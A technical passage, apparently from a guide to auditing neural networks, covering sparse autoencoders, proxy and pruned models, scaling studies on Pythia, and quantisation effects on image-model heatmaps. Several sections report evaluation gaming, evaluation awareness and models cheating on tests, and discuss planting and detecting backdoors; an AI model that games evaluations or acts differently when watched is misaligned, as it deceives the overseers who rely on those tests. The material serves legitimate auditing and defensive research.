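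A lens also doesn't show what a layer contributes to the output. Because it is trained to predict the model's final answer, it may extract that answer from an activation before the model itself has computed it. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared where toxic words were most visible in an 8-billion-parameter model with where an intervention reduced toxicity most. MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but changing them reduced it the most. MLP inputs showed a lot, and changing them made the output more toxic. Six kinds of location are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results show that an auditor can't use a lens in place of patching to choose where to intervene.

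### Training or reusing a feature dictionary

An SAE with 131,072 features has 16 features for each dimension of the 70B model's residual stream. It takes up 4.3 GB, so it fits on almost any card, but training it takes about 34 GB, excluding the data.

Collecting the training data for an SAE takes longer than training it. Suppose the auditor trains on a billion tokens from layer 40, a third as many as Goodfire used for its SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking. The recorded activations fill 16.4 TB at 16 bits. On the card from the streaming example, running the first 40 layers takes about eight days, and training the SAE takes another day and a half. Covering every layer would multiply the storage and training time by 80, although a single run through the model could supply the activations for all the layers.

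Few auditors could repeat the largest public release of feature dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides SAEs for every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also provides transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate part of the network, typically an MLP. The project trained more than a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes, roughly 84,000 times as much as recording all layers of the 70B example for a million tokens.

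Reusing such a dictionary saves computing time and lets several auditors examine the same numbered features, check one another's descriptions and build on earlier findings. Google DeepMind also offers versions for the chat-tuned models, which is useful because a dictionary trained on a base model may fit the chat version's activations less well.

A released dictionary fits only the model, layer and type of activation its developers trained it on. An auditor of Llama 3.1 70B, for example, cannot use the Gemma dictionaries and has to find or train one for that model. Different preprocessing, such as rescaling the activations, also spoils the results, and rounding or pruning the model may do the same. Before using a dictionary, the auditor should run a few thousand tokens through it and compare the reconstruction error with the published value.

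### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE divides each activation into a part that its features describe and a remainder:

h = D(z) + ε

Here D(z) is the reconstruction and ε is the reconstruction error, which a search through the features does not cover. If the SAE explains 90% of the variance, the typical size of ε is still √0.1, or about 32%, of the typical distance between an activation and the mean.

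Weak properties are especially likely to end up there. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and an activation has a positive component of size a along it. For this feature, training with the usual penalty minimises

(a − z)² + λz

The best value is z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak signals and shrinks strong ones. Some SAEs have no such penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each token.

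A feature dictionary may have no feature for a rare property. If a property appears in one token out of 100,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance there, leaving it out adds only about a millionth of the total variance to the error, so there is little training pressure to learn a feature for it. An auditor looking for a rarely triggered backdoor can therefore learn almost nothing about the tokens that trigger it from a low average error on ordinary text.

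The auditor can measure how much of a particular result depends on the remainder. For a linear probe with direction w,

w · h = w · D(z) + w · ε

so the score splits into a part from the features and a part from the error. If the second part alone separates the labelled examples, the SAE has missed some of what the probe uses.

The same split works for effects on the output. For two prompts with activations h and h′, the first-order estimate is

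∇M · (h′ − h) = Σ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)(∇M · dᵢ) + ∇M · (ε′ − ε)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. One backward pass gives the estimates for all 131,072 features and for the error. If the total is 2.0 and the features add up to 1.5, a quarter of the estimated effect comes from ε, and no list of features can account for it. The auditor should then patch the most important features exactly, adding the original ε back each time so that the reconstruction error does not change the output by itself.

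To check a claim that a property is absent, the auditor should also train a probe directly on ε, using labelled examples of the property. The recordings already contain the data needed for this probe. If the probe detects the property but the search through the features did not, the property is present in the model and the dictionary has missed it.

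## Auditing a smaller or pruned model in place of the large one

When the full model is too large or too slow for an experiment, the auditor can examine a different network, called a proxy model, and try to apply the findings to the full model. Llama 3.1 8B takes 16 GB at 16 bits, compared with 141 GB for the 70B example, and has a fifth as many MLP neurons. Patching every neuron at all tokens together takes about an hour instead of almost two days. But a proxy may produce the same answers by different means, so the auditor needs a reason to think that a finding also holds for the full model.

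### Three substitutes

Developers often release several sizes of a model, trained on similar data with a similar recipe. An auditor who studies an 8B model to learn about the 70B version assumes that training produced the same concepts and mechanisms at both sizes. This assumption fails if the larger model has learned something the smaller one could not, or solves the same task in another way. The developers may also have fine-tuned the two sizes differently.

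A distilled model, or student, learns to imitate a larger model, its teacher, by matching the teacher's token probabilities or by training on text the teacher generated. An auditor who studies the student in place of the teacher assumes that the two also work alike inside, which distillation on outputs does not ensure. Suppose part of the teacher computes h = W₁x and then y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, a student with the matrices QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ computes the same y from every x, but its activation is Qh instead of h. A probe fitted to the student's activations would therefore usually give wrong results on the teacher's.

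The student also learns to imitate the teacher only on the texts its developers chose. If a backdoor trigger appears in one text in a million and the developers distil on 100,000 texts, there is a 90% chance that the student is never trained on the teacher's response to the trigger. Other traits can pass to a student unnoticed, as the preference for pandas did in Masud and Shefa's experiment. But their students and teacher started with the same weights, which is impossible when the student is smaller.

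Pruning removes weights or whole attention heads from the full model and usually leaves the rest unchanged. An auditor who studies the pruned model instead assumes that the removed parts contributed little to the property being audited. Most methods choose what to remove by the size of the weights or by their effect on the model's output for ordinary text, so they can remove weights that a rare behaviour depends on.

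Pruning also saves less memory than it seems to, because a zero takes up as much space as any other number. If half the weights are zero, storing only the other half, plus one bit per weight to mark the positions, takes 9 bits per original weight. That is 79 GB for the 70B example, more than an 8-bit copy takes. Removing half the attention heads would save only about 11 GB. Pruning therefore matters to auditors mainly when someone else has already pruned the model.

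### Carrying a direction between models

A steering vector from the 8B model does not fit the 70B one, because their activations have 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. The auditor can fit a map between them by running the same texts through both models and choosing the matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖h(large) − A h(small)‖²

If A maps the small model's activations to the large model's, a steering vector v from the small model becomes Av in the large one. A probe from the small model needs a map B in the opposite direction, which estimates the small model's activations from the large model's. The probe's score is then w · (B h(large)), where w is the probe's weight vector and h(large) is the large model's activation.

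Fitting either map still requires running the full model to make recordings. An auditor who can run labelled examples through the full model might as well fit the probe there. A map is more useful for testing dozens of directions that took a lot of work to find in the small model. Least squares favours the directions with the most variance, so the map may lose a property that accounts for little of it. The map also returns a vector for any input, so the auditor should compare the effect of Av on the full model with that of random vectors of the same length.

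Reusing the method that produced a vector is often simpler than transferring the vector itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies one method of building probes and steering vectors to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Each model gets its own direction, so the auditor does not have to assume that the directions in different models are related.

### The same heads at six sizes

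*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence both for and against assuming that a mechanism found in a model of one size also operates in a model of another. They studied the names task from the patching experiments in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all the sizes on the same data in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. Every model preferred the right name on at least 99% of the prompts.

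Gupta and colleagues found retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its score, in all six models. Each model had between 27 and 389 heads that met the criterion, and the number did not grow steadily with model size. Gupta and colleagues also studied two copy-suppression heads in each model, which attend to the name the model is about to give and lower its score. These heads are weaker evidence that a mechanism recurs, because the selection rule always included each model's two highest-scoring heads, even if they fell below the test's threshold. In the smallest model, only one of the two passed.

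They then set the outputs of the strongest retrieval heads to zero. Let m be the score of the right name minus the score of the other name, in logits, the model's raw token scores. The direct contribution of a head or MLP is the amount by which its output raises m when the model's final scoring step reads it. The damage and the model's response consist of these parts:

- **D**, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads no longer make.
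- **R**, the release, is the amount by which the copy-suppression heads suppress the right name less than before.
- **B**, the backup response, is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and MLPs.
- **N** is the effect of the final normalisation, which rescales the last vector before scoring.
- **H**, the output harm, is the fall in m.

They satisfy

H = D − R − B − N

This equation follows from the definitions, apart from small numerical errors, so the experiment's findings are the sizes of the terms.

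Removing ten heads does 1.3 logits of damage in one model and 3.7 in another, so comparing models with the same number of heads removed would be misleading. Gupta and colleagues instead removed more and more heads and interpolated to estimate the effect at D = 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, the other components and the normalisation added back about 0.55 logits, which repaired all of the damage and left m slightly higher than before. In the 12B model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits of damage remained in the output.

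They chose the heads on a separate set, then repeated the test on 2,000 new prompts with deficits of about 0.8 logits. The share repaired is (D − H) / D.

| Pythia model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup B | Normalisation N | Harm H | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
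| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models all repaired the damage completely, while the three larger ones repaired less than half of it. An auditor who had tested only the smaller models would have seen consistent results and wrongly expected full repair at 12B. The smaller models also repaired the damage in different ways. Release accounted for most of the repair at 410M but none at 1B, where a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive backup response.

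Gupta and colleagues attribute the release to how much suppression there was to begin with. The copy-suppression heads normally lower m by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model, so losing that suppression can raise m more in the smaller model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first favour the right name too strongly and then use suppression to correct this. The two effects broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits the explanation but does not establish it. The early excess also disappears when the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name.

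The larger models still have protective heads. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 backup heads in the 12B model at their normal outputs, which kept the heads from responding to the damage, the harm increased by 0.30 logits. Other heads may cancel much of this protection, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

The choice of model can affect any causal claim. Removing the strongest retrieval heads from the 410M model leaves its preference for the right name intact, so the heads would seem unnecessary from this test alone. In the same test on the 12B model, about two thirds of the heads' contribution is missing from the output.

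### Judging compression on a small model

Developers and auditors often try a compression method on a small model first. To test this practice, Gupta and colleagues rounded the attention weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits and measured H/D, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output. H/D was 0.55 in Pythia-410M and 0.91 in Pythia-12B, though it did not rise steadily between them. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. A small model's outputs can therefore look normal because other components have compensated for the damage, and a larger model may not compensate in the same way.

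The paper's evidence does not fully support its subtitle, which says that compression hurts more as language models scale. The paper compares models with roughly equal internal damage, but the same quantiser may do less internal damage to a larger model. In two of the Pythia models, 4-bit rounding never produced the intended deficit of 0.5 logits, even with 170 heads rounded in one of them. The results therefore don't conflict with earlier findings that larger models can be more stable under quantisation. They show that an auditor cannot infer the internal damage from a small model's outputs, or assume that a larger model's outputs will show as little of it.

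Pruning gave a less regular pattern. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the eligible heads, using either masks that removed many of the top ten retrieval heads or ordinary random masks. When many of the top retrieval heads were removed, repair shrank as model size increased but stayed positive. With the ordinary random masks, it varied around zero with no clear trend.

These results all come from one task with template sentences. The main suite stops at 12 billion parameters and has one training run per size, so the confidence intervals cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. The compression tests also left the copy-suppression heads unchanged, whereas a real quantiser would round them too. A 70B model could repair more or less than the 12B one, so the auditor should judge a compressed copy on a paired sample from the model in question.

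### Behaviours that small models may lack

A proxy sometimes lacks the behaviour the auditor wants to study. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and evaluation gaming is a change in its behaviour as a result. Read and colleagues (2026) found evaluation gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, but did not find the same in smaller models.

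Small models can still contain related information. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report that the ability to detect evaluations follows a power law, growing in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a fixed exponent. Their models include Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and versions of Gemma 3 and Phi-3. Their finding need not contradict Read and colleagues, because a model's activations can distinguish tests from ordinary prompts even if the model never acts on the difference.

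A reliable power law would let auditors predict a large model's evaluation awareness from smaller models, but not the size at which a model starts to change its behaviour. Two sizes of Llama are too few to test for a power law, since one can pass exactly through any two such points. Auditors also cannot assume that the best layer stays at the same relative depth, because *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the depth at which models represent evaluation awareness changes with their size.

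Training matters as well as size. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment in which Neo Research, a Singapore-based laboratory, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The laboratory measured evaluation awareness at 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three are very large models, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This is a press account, and the scores come from only one kind of scenario.

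The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied a related behaviour, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of solving the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations, but no clear trend with model capability. A proxy of similar size from another developer may therefore be no better a guide than a smaller model from the large model's own developer.

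### Feature dictionaries on pruned models

A model with some weights set to zero keeps its original width and number of layers, so the auditor can apply existing probes and SAEs to it without a map. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested this with three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input it usually receives and removes the weights with the lowest products in each row. A weight of 0.1 with an input of 20 has a product of 2, and a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1 has a product of 0.5, so Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first.

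The table shows how well a released SAE, trained on the original Gemma 3 1B, reconstructed the activations of pruned copies.

| Copy of Gemma 3 1B | Variance left unexplained | Active features per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Magnitude, 30% removed | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
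| Magnitude, 50% removed | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1 million |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that released SAEs remain usable on models pruned by Wanda up to 50%. This is much less reassuring given the perplexity of 34,020 at 50%, which means that the SAE is reconstructing the activations of a broken model. A few directions may hold most of the variance and survive the pruning, which would keep the reconstruction error low even if the other directions were badly damaged. Wanda did less damage to Llama 3.2 1B, whose perplexity rose from 17.7 to 20.9 at 30% and to 53.1 at 50%, but the test of released SAEs did not include that model.

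*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the original model with SAEs trained on a pruned version. The pruned models were GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B with half their weights removed by the Wanda method. At layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, and the new one explained 88.3%. The gap was wider for the MLP's output, where the original explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%. The original MLP SAE still did better on a test of whether intervening on its features could change one fact about a city or person without changing others.

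The MLP figures are inconsistent, however. The pruned model's prediction loss without an SAE should not depend on which SAE is tested, but Gupte and colleagues list it as 5.06 for the original SAE and 3.13 for the new one. The two rows probably come from different set-ups. The residual-stream figures do not have this discrepancy and support reusing the original SAE there, at least for reconstruction.

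The two papers also report different errors for the released SAEs. At the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with half the weights removed by Wanda, the SAE left 13% of the residual stream's variance unexplained in Gupte and colleagues' test and 37% in Borobia and colleagues' test, where it had left 27% unexplained before pruning. An auditor should therefore measure the error on both the original and the pruned model with the same software and text, rather than only comparing the pruned model's error with a published figure.

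Borobia and colleagues tested whether individual features survive pruning, which reconstruction does not show. They trained new SAEs on the pruned models and counted a feature from the original SAE as surviving if it and a feature in the new SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Gemma 3 1B, 67% of features survived after Wanda removed 30% of the weights. Rare features seemed to survive best. With magnitude pruning at 30%, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

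These survival rates may reflect how the SAEs were trained more than the effects of pruning. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4% of their features by this test. The comparisons between original and pruned models appear to have used the same starting values, which would make the SAEs resemble each other. Training also changes a feature mainly when it is active, so rare features may have stayed closer to their starting values. The result therefore does not guarantee that pruning will preserve a rare safety-relevant feature.

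Borobia and colleagues then tested whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. They took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, removed each one in turn, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2%. The model does not necessarily rely on a feature that survives, so a list of surviving features is a poor guide to which features to patch.

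The near-equality may partly be an artefact. The experiment replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, so each measured change probably also included the reconstruction error. That error would be the same for both groups and could hide differences between single features. Adding the error back, as described earlier for patching with SAEs, would give a cleaner test.

### Proper uses of a proxy

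A small model is useful for developing audit methods. Llama 3.1 8B has the same kind of layers and the same tokenizer as the 70B model, so the auditor can use it to find misaligned tokens, check that prompt pairs differ clearly on the output measure, and estimate how many examples a probe needs.

The auditor can also plant a known backdoor in a small model and test whether the auditing tools find it. Training a 1-billion-parameter model with Adam takes about 16 GB of memory before activations, compared with 1.1 TB for the 70B example. If a probe misses the planted backdoor, the method needs improvement, but even if the probe finds it, the auditor still does not know how sensitive the probe would be on the full model, where training may hide the trigger differently.

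Proxies are equally useful for generating hypotheses. The auditor should carry over a rule for finding components, because head 12 of layer 9 in one model has no counterpart with the same number in another. Gupta and colleagues' retrieval score is one such rule. On each prompt, a head gets half a point if the model predicts the right name and the head's strongest attention from the final position falls on that name. It gets another half point if its strongest attention from the second mention of the repeated name falls on the first mention. A head that averages at least 0.1 over the prompts counts as a retrieval head, in a model of any size.

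The auditor then fixes the rule, the output measure and the effect size that would count as confirmation, and tests the rule on new prompts in the full model. With streaming, a shortlist from a proxy is quick to check even on a card with little memory. It helps to develop the hypothesis on two or three model sizes, including the largest that fits. If the effect changes between sizes, the auditor knows not to extrapolate, but the Pythia results show that agreement among small models does not guarantee the same effect in the large one.

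An auditor who finds nothing in the proxy should still search the full model just as widely, because the behaviour may appear only at the larger size. If the auditor cannot run the full model, they must state any claim about internals as a claim about the proxy. They can then describe the full model's internals only as a hypothesis, and use behavioural tests on the deployed service to check what that hypothesis predicts about its answers.

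## Image models and image-text models

A language model's weights usually take more memory than anything else in an audit. Image models tend to be much smaller, and their weights often fit on an ordinary graphics card. But one image can produce millions of activation values at a single layer, so storing activations is usually the main memory problem.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Deeper layers have more filters but much smaller maps, so the early layers take most of the memory.

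VGG-19, for example, has 16 convolutional layers. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the first layer produces 64 full-size maps, or 3.2 million numbers, and the last produces 512 maps of 14 × 14, or 100,000 numbers. Storing the outputs of all 16 layers takes 30 MB per image at 16 bits per number, and the first four layers account for 65% of that. An auditor who records only the last four needs 0.8 MB per image, but loses most of the detail about where in the image each pattern appears. The number of weights instead grows with depth, from fewer than 2,000 in the first layer to 2.4 million in the last convolutional layer.

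### Vision transformers

The tokens of a vision transformer are square patches of the image. An image R pixels wide and high, with patches of p pixels, gives

tokens = (R / p)²

With 14×14-pixel patches, a 224×224 image gives 256 tokens and a 448×448 image gives 1,024. Doubling the resolution therefore makes the residual stream four times as large and the attention patterns about 16 times as large.

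DINOv2 ViT-giant is an image encoder, a network that turns images into vectors. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on its successor, lists the ViT-giant configuration: 1.1 billion parameters, 40 layers, a width of 1,536, an MLP length of 4,096, 24 attention heads and patches of 14 pixels. Besides the patches, the model has four registers, spare tokens that correspond to no part of the image, and a class token, whose vector summarizes the whole image. A 224-pixel image therefore has 261 tokens, and its residual stream at one layer takes 261 × 1,536 × 2 = 801,792 bytes. The table gives the memory use at 16 bits.

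| What the auditor records | One image, 224 pixels | One image, 448 pixels | A million images, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 0.80 MB | 3.2 MB | 0.80 TB |
| Residual stream, 40 layers | 32 MB | 126 MB | 32 TB |
| Inner MLP vectors, 40 layers | 86 MB | 337 MB | 86 TB |
| Attention patterns, 40 layers | 131 MB | 2.0 GB | 131 TB |
| Class token and mean of the patches, 40 layers | 0.25 MB | 0.25 MB | 0.25 TB |

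The weights take only 2.2 GB, so rounding them would save almost no memory. Storing a full recording is often pointless because running the images again is about as fast as reading it back. On the card from the streaming example, running a million 224-pixel images through this encoder takes about 1.6 hours, while reading the 32 TB recording from a disk at 5 GB per second takes 1.8 hours. Keeping only the last row of the table, and running the images again when a question requires more data, is usually better. Storage makes more sense for the larger DINOv3 encoder, which has 6.7 billion parameters, because a million images take about 7.5 hours to run and 3.7 hours to read back, although the recording fills 66 TB.

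In a vision encoder, unlike in a language model, every patch attends to every other patch. Comparing first vectors can therefore reveal recording errors only in the input to the first layer, where the class token's vector should be the same for every image.

Lowering the resolution also saves memory, but it changes what the model receives. Shrinking a photograph from 1,344 pixels to 224 reduces a road sign from 60 pixels wide to 10, smaller than one patch. The auditor should use the deployed model's own resizing and cropping, and keep some of the processed images to check what is still visible.

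### Which vectors to probe

Researchers usually probe an image encoder at the residual stream after the last layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on 15 vision encoders, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 18 labelled image datasets. They averaged the patch vectors of each image and trained linear probes on eight kinds of vector from each encoder's layers. The best choice of layer and vector beat the final residual stream by up to 10 percentage points. In 65% of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset, the best vector was the MLP's hidden vector, taken after the nonlinear function.

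Choosing the best residual-stream layer recovered only 32% of the possible gain on average. Using the last layer's inner MLP vectors recovered 42% without a search, and choosing the best layer for them recovered 78%. The searches chose the best layer on the test images, so these gains are somewhat too high. The inner vectors also have more dimensions than the residual stream, 2.7 times as many in DINOv2 ViT-giant, so they give the probe more features but need more storage.

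The gains were largest on images unlike the ones the encoders learned from. For a DINOv2 model with 307 million parameters, the best choice raised accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but raised it from 59.6% to 68.0% on Quickdraw, a set of quick line drawings. This may explain why Skean and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary photographs kept rising towards the last layers. Audits often concern unusual images, so a failed probe on the last residual stream is weak evidence that a property is absent. A pilot over layers should include the inner MLP vectors. The auditor has to average these during the run, because they can't be computed later from the averaged residual stream.

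### Grad-CAM and LIME

Many audits of image classifiers use heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to the answer. Grad-CAM makes one from a single layer, usually the last convolutional one. Let A(c) be the feature map of channel c and y the score of the class in question. Grad-CAM computes

w(c) = the mean of ∂y/∂A(c) over all positions

heatmap = max(0, Σ w(c) A(c))

Suppose one channel responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.5 for "bicycle", and another responds to sky and has a weight of −0.2. At a position where the channels have values of 4 and 1, the heatmap's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where they have values of 0 and 3, the weighted sum is −0.6, so the heatmap's value is zero.

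Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a short backward pass through the layers after the chosen layer. In VGG-19, the activations and gradients it needs take 0.4 MB at 16 bits, so it works even when the gradients of the whole network would not fit in memory. The map is coarse, at 14 × 14 cells. On a vision transformer, the auditor can arrange the patch vectors in their original grid and treat each coordinate as a channel. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch vectors after the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the auditor has to use an earlier layer.

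LIME is a behavioural test, though auditors often use it alongside internal ones. It hides random parts of the image, records the model's answer for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to these answers, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients show how much each part contributed. LIME needs no more memory than an ordinary forward pass, but it requires many passes. With 1,000 altered copies per image, 10,000 images would take about 16 hours on DINOv2 ViT-giant, compared with about a minute for Grad-CAM.

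### The same answer with a different heatmap

In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that a compressed network can give the right answer while its heatmap moves off the object. They pruned and distilled VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG-19, and compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. To avoid penalising a network for wrong answers, they counted only images it labelled correctly.

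| Network | Parameters | Heatmap's highest point falls on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2 million | 80.2% |
| Distilled | 0.29 million | 67.3% |
| Whole filters removed | 3.27 million | 75.3% |
| Single weights removed | 0.53 million | 75.4% |

This is much heavier compression than most auditors would use, and the smaller networks were also less accurate overall. Three other heatmap methods gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

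Park and colleagues largely prevented the shift by penalizing heatmaps that differed from the original network's during training. This raised the distilled network's score from 67.3% to 79.1%. But once a developer has trained a copy to match heatmaps, a match is much weaker evidence that the copy works like the original.

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) asked the same question about quantisation in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*. They fine-tuned five convolutional networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, with 2,250 images in all. They then rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits and compared the heatmaps with those of the 32-bit networks by correlation, structural similarity (a score that combines brightness, contrast and pattern) and overlap of the most important 20% of pixels. The overlap is the area marked in both maps divided by the area marked in at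 least one. In each pair of figures, the first is for 8 bits and the second for 4.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation | LIME correlation | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.977, 0.975 | 0.987, 0.984 | 0.799, 0.780 |
| VGG-19 | 0.982, 0.958 | 0.963, 0.831 | 0.692, 0.439 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.878, 0.715 | 0.825, 0.556 | 0.432, 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811, 0.748 | 0.384, 0.284 | 0.168, 0.146 |
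| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670, 0.593 | 0.228, 0.109 | 0.143, 0.128 |

The networks ranked in the same order by structural similarity as by correlation. DenseNet-161 barely changed even at 4 bits. For VGG-19, an overlap of 0.692 means the two maps share 82% of their important pixels, and 0.439 means 61%. Two random maps would have an overlap of about 0.11, so EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps agreed with the originals little better than chance, even at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues describe the network's accuracy as still competitive but give no figures. In one example, its confidence in the answer fell from 0.92 to 0.54 at 8 bits, so its output had changed too.

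Some of the disagreement could come from LIME itself. It uses random masks, so two runs on the same network can differ, and Rabbi and colleagues don't report how much. MobileNetV2's LIME maps were also poor at 32 bits, so there was little in them to preserve at lower precision. The researchers tested each map by removing the pixels it marked as important and, separately, by adding them back to a blurred image. With a good map, the network's confidence falls quickly in the first test and recovers quickly in the second. At 32 bits, the difference between the two scores was 0.425 for VGG-19 but only 0.056 for MobileNetV2.

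The quantised networks' heatmaps mostly did about as well on the same test as those from the original networks. With Grad-CAM, the difference for DenseNet-161 was 0.368 at 32 bits and 0.364 at 4 bits, and EfficientNet-B0's rose from 0.243 to 0.291. A heatmap from a quantised copy can therefore explain the copy reasonably well but the full model badly.

When rounding turned a right answer into a wrong one, the Grad-CAM maps from before and after rounding were usually negatively correlated. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the network had switched to other parts of the image. But each map may have been computed for the class its own network chose. In a two-class task, evidence for one class is evidence against the other, so the maps would differ even if both networks relied on the same parts of the image.

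The study covers two easy tasks and no transformers, so its ranking of architectures may not hold elsewhere. All five networks fit on any modern GPU at 32 bits, so an auditor has no reason to round them unless the provider does.

### Quantised encoders

Vision transformers are sensitive to how the software rounds their activations. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) rounded both weights and activations in five encoders. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for two of them: CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

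| Quantiser | CLIP at 8, 6 and 4 bits | DINOv2 at 8, 6 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None (32 bits) | 68.3% | 83.3% |
| Simple rounding | 34.0%, 0.2%, 0.1% | 19.2%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| PTQ4ViT | 67.7%, 51.6%, 0.4% | 83.0%, 78.5%, 0.0% |
| RepQ-ViT | 67.4%, 53.3%, 1.8% | 82.3%, 19.6%, 4.5% |

Simple rounding to 8 bits ruins DINOv2, but quantising it to 8 bits with PTQ4ViT does almost no damage. At 6 bits, the results of two quantisers designed for vision transformers differ by 59 points. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the bit width alone whether an image encoder is nearly intact or useless.

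Kim and colleagues trace most of the damage to a few tokens with extremely large activations. These outliers appear in the early layers of language models, often at fixed tokens such as the start marker, and in the middle layers of vision encoders, usually on background patches. The outlier tokens in vision encoders carry little information about the particular image. In one encoder, outlier vectors from different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.26 for ordinary patches.

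The outliers also matter for recordings because they occur in the inner MLP vectors, the kind that worked best in Odonnat and colleagues' probes. An auditor who averages patches should check how much the average changes without the outliers. Kim and colleagues' remedy inserts prepared tokens in the middle of the network and deletes the worst outliers, so an auditor recording from a model that uses it should also record which patches remain.

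Rounding also weakens fine distinctions first, as the earlier noise calculation predicts. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, applied 16 quantisation methods to ten CLIP-type models. Quantisation preserved the directions in which the activations varied most, but mostly removed those with little variation. In nearly 40% of the 8-bit tests, the models' confidence matched their accuracy better than before, and the models usually became more robust to noise and blur.

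But they also relied more on misleading backgrounds. Bouguerra and colleagues measured this as the drop in accuracy from ordinary animal photographs to ones where the usual cues mislead, divided by the ordinary accuracy. Simple rounding raised this relative drop by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. If a model scores 80% on the ordinary photographs and 60% on the others, its relative drop is 25%. At 4 bits it would be about 37%, so an auditor who estimated from the 4-bit copy how much the full model depends on backgrounds would overestimate it by half.

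Outputs that look good can still contain similar errors. *PTQ4SAM3* (2026) describes a quantised segmentation model, which outlines the object named in a prompt. When an earlier quantiser was used, the model sometimes drew a plausible outline around a related but wrong object.

Little is known about how rounding affects probes or features in an encoder with a billion parameters, though such an encoder rarely needs rounding for an audit. Kim and colleagues' main tests used encoders with roughly 90 million parameters, and Odonnat and colleagues went up to 7 billion but did not quantise anything.

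Feature dictionaries for vision also need little memory. At DINOv2 ViT-giant's width, an SAE with 12,288 features has 38 million parameters, so SAEs for all 40 layers would take only 3 GB in total at 16 bits. Researchers have trained SAEs on CLIP, for example in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), but auditors of a billion-parameter encoder may well have to train their own. A million images provide 256 million patches per layer. As with text, it is better to take a few patches from each of many images.

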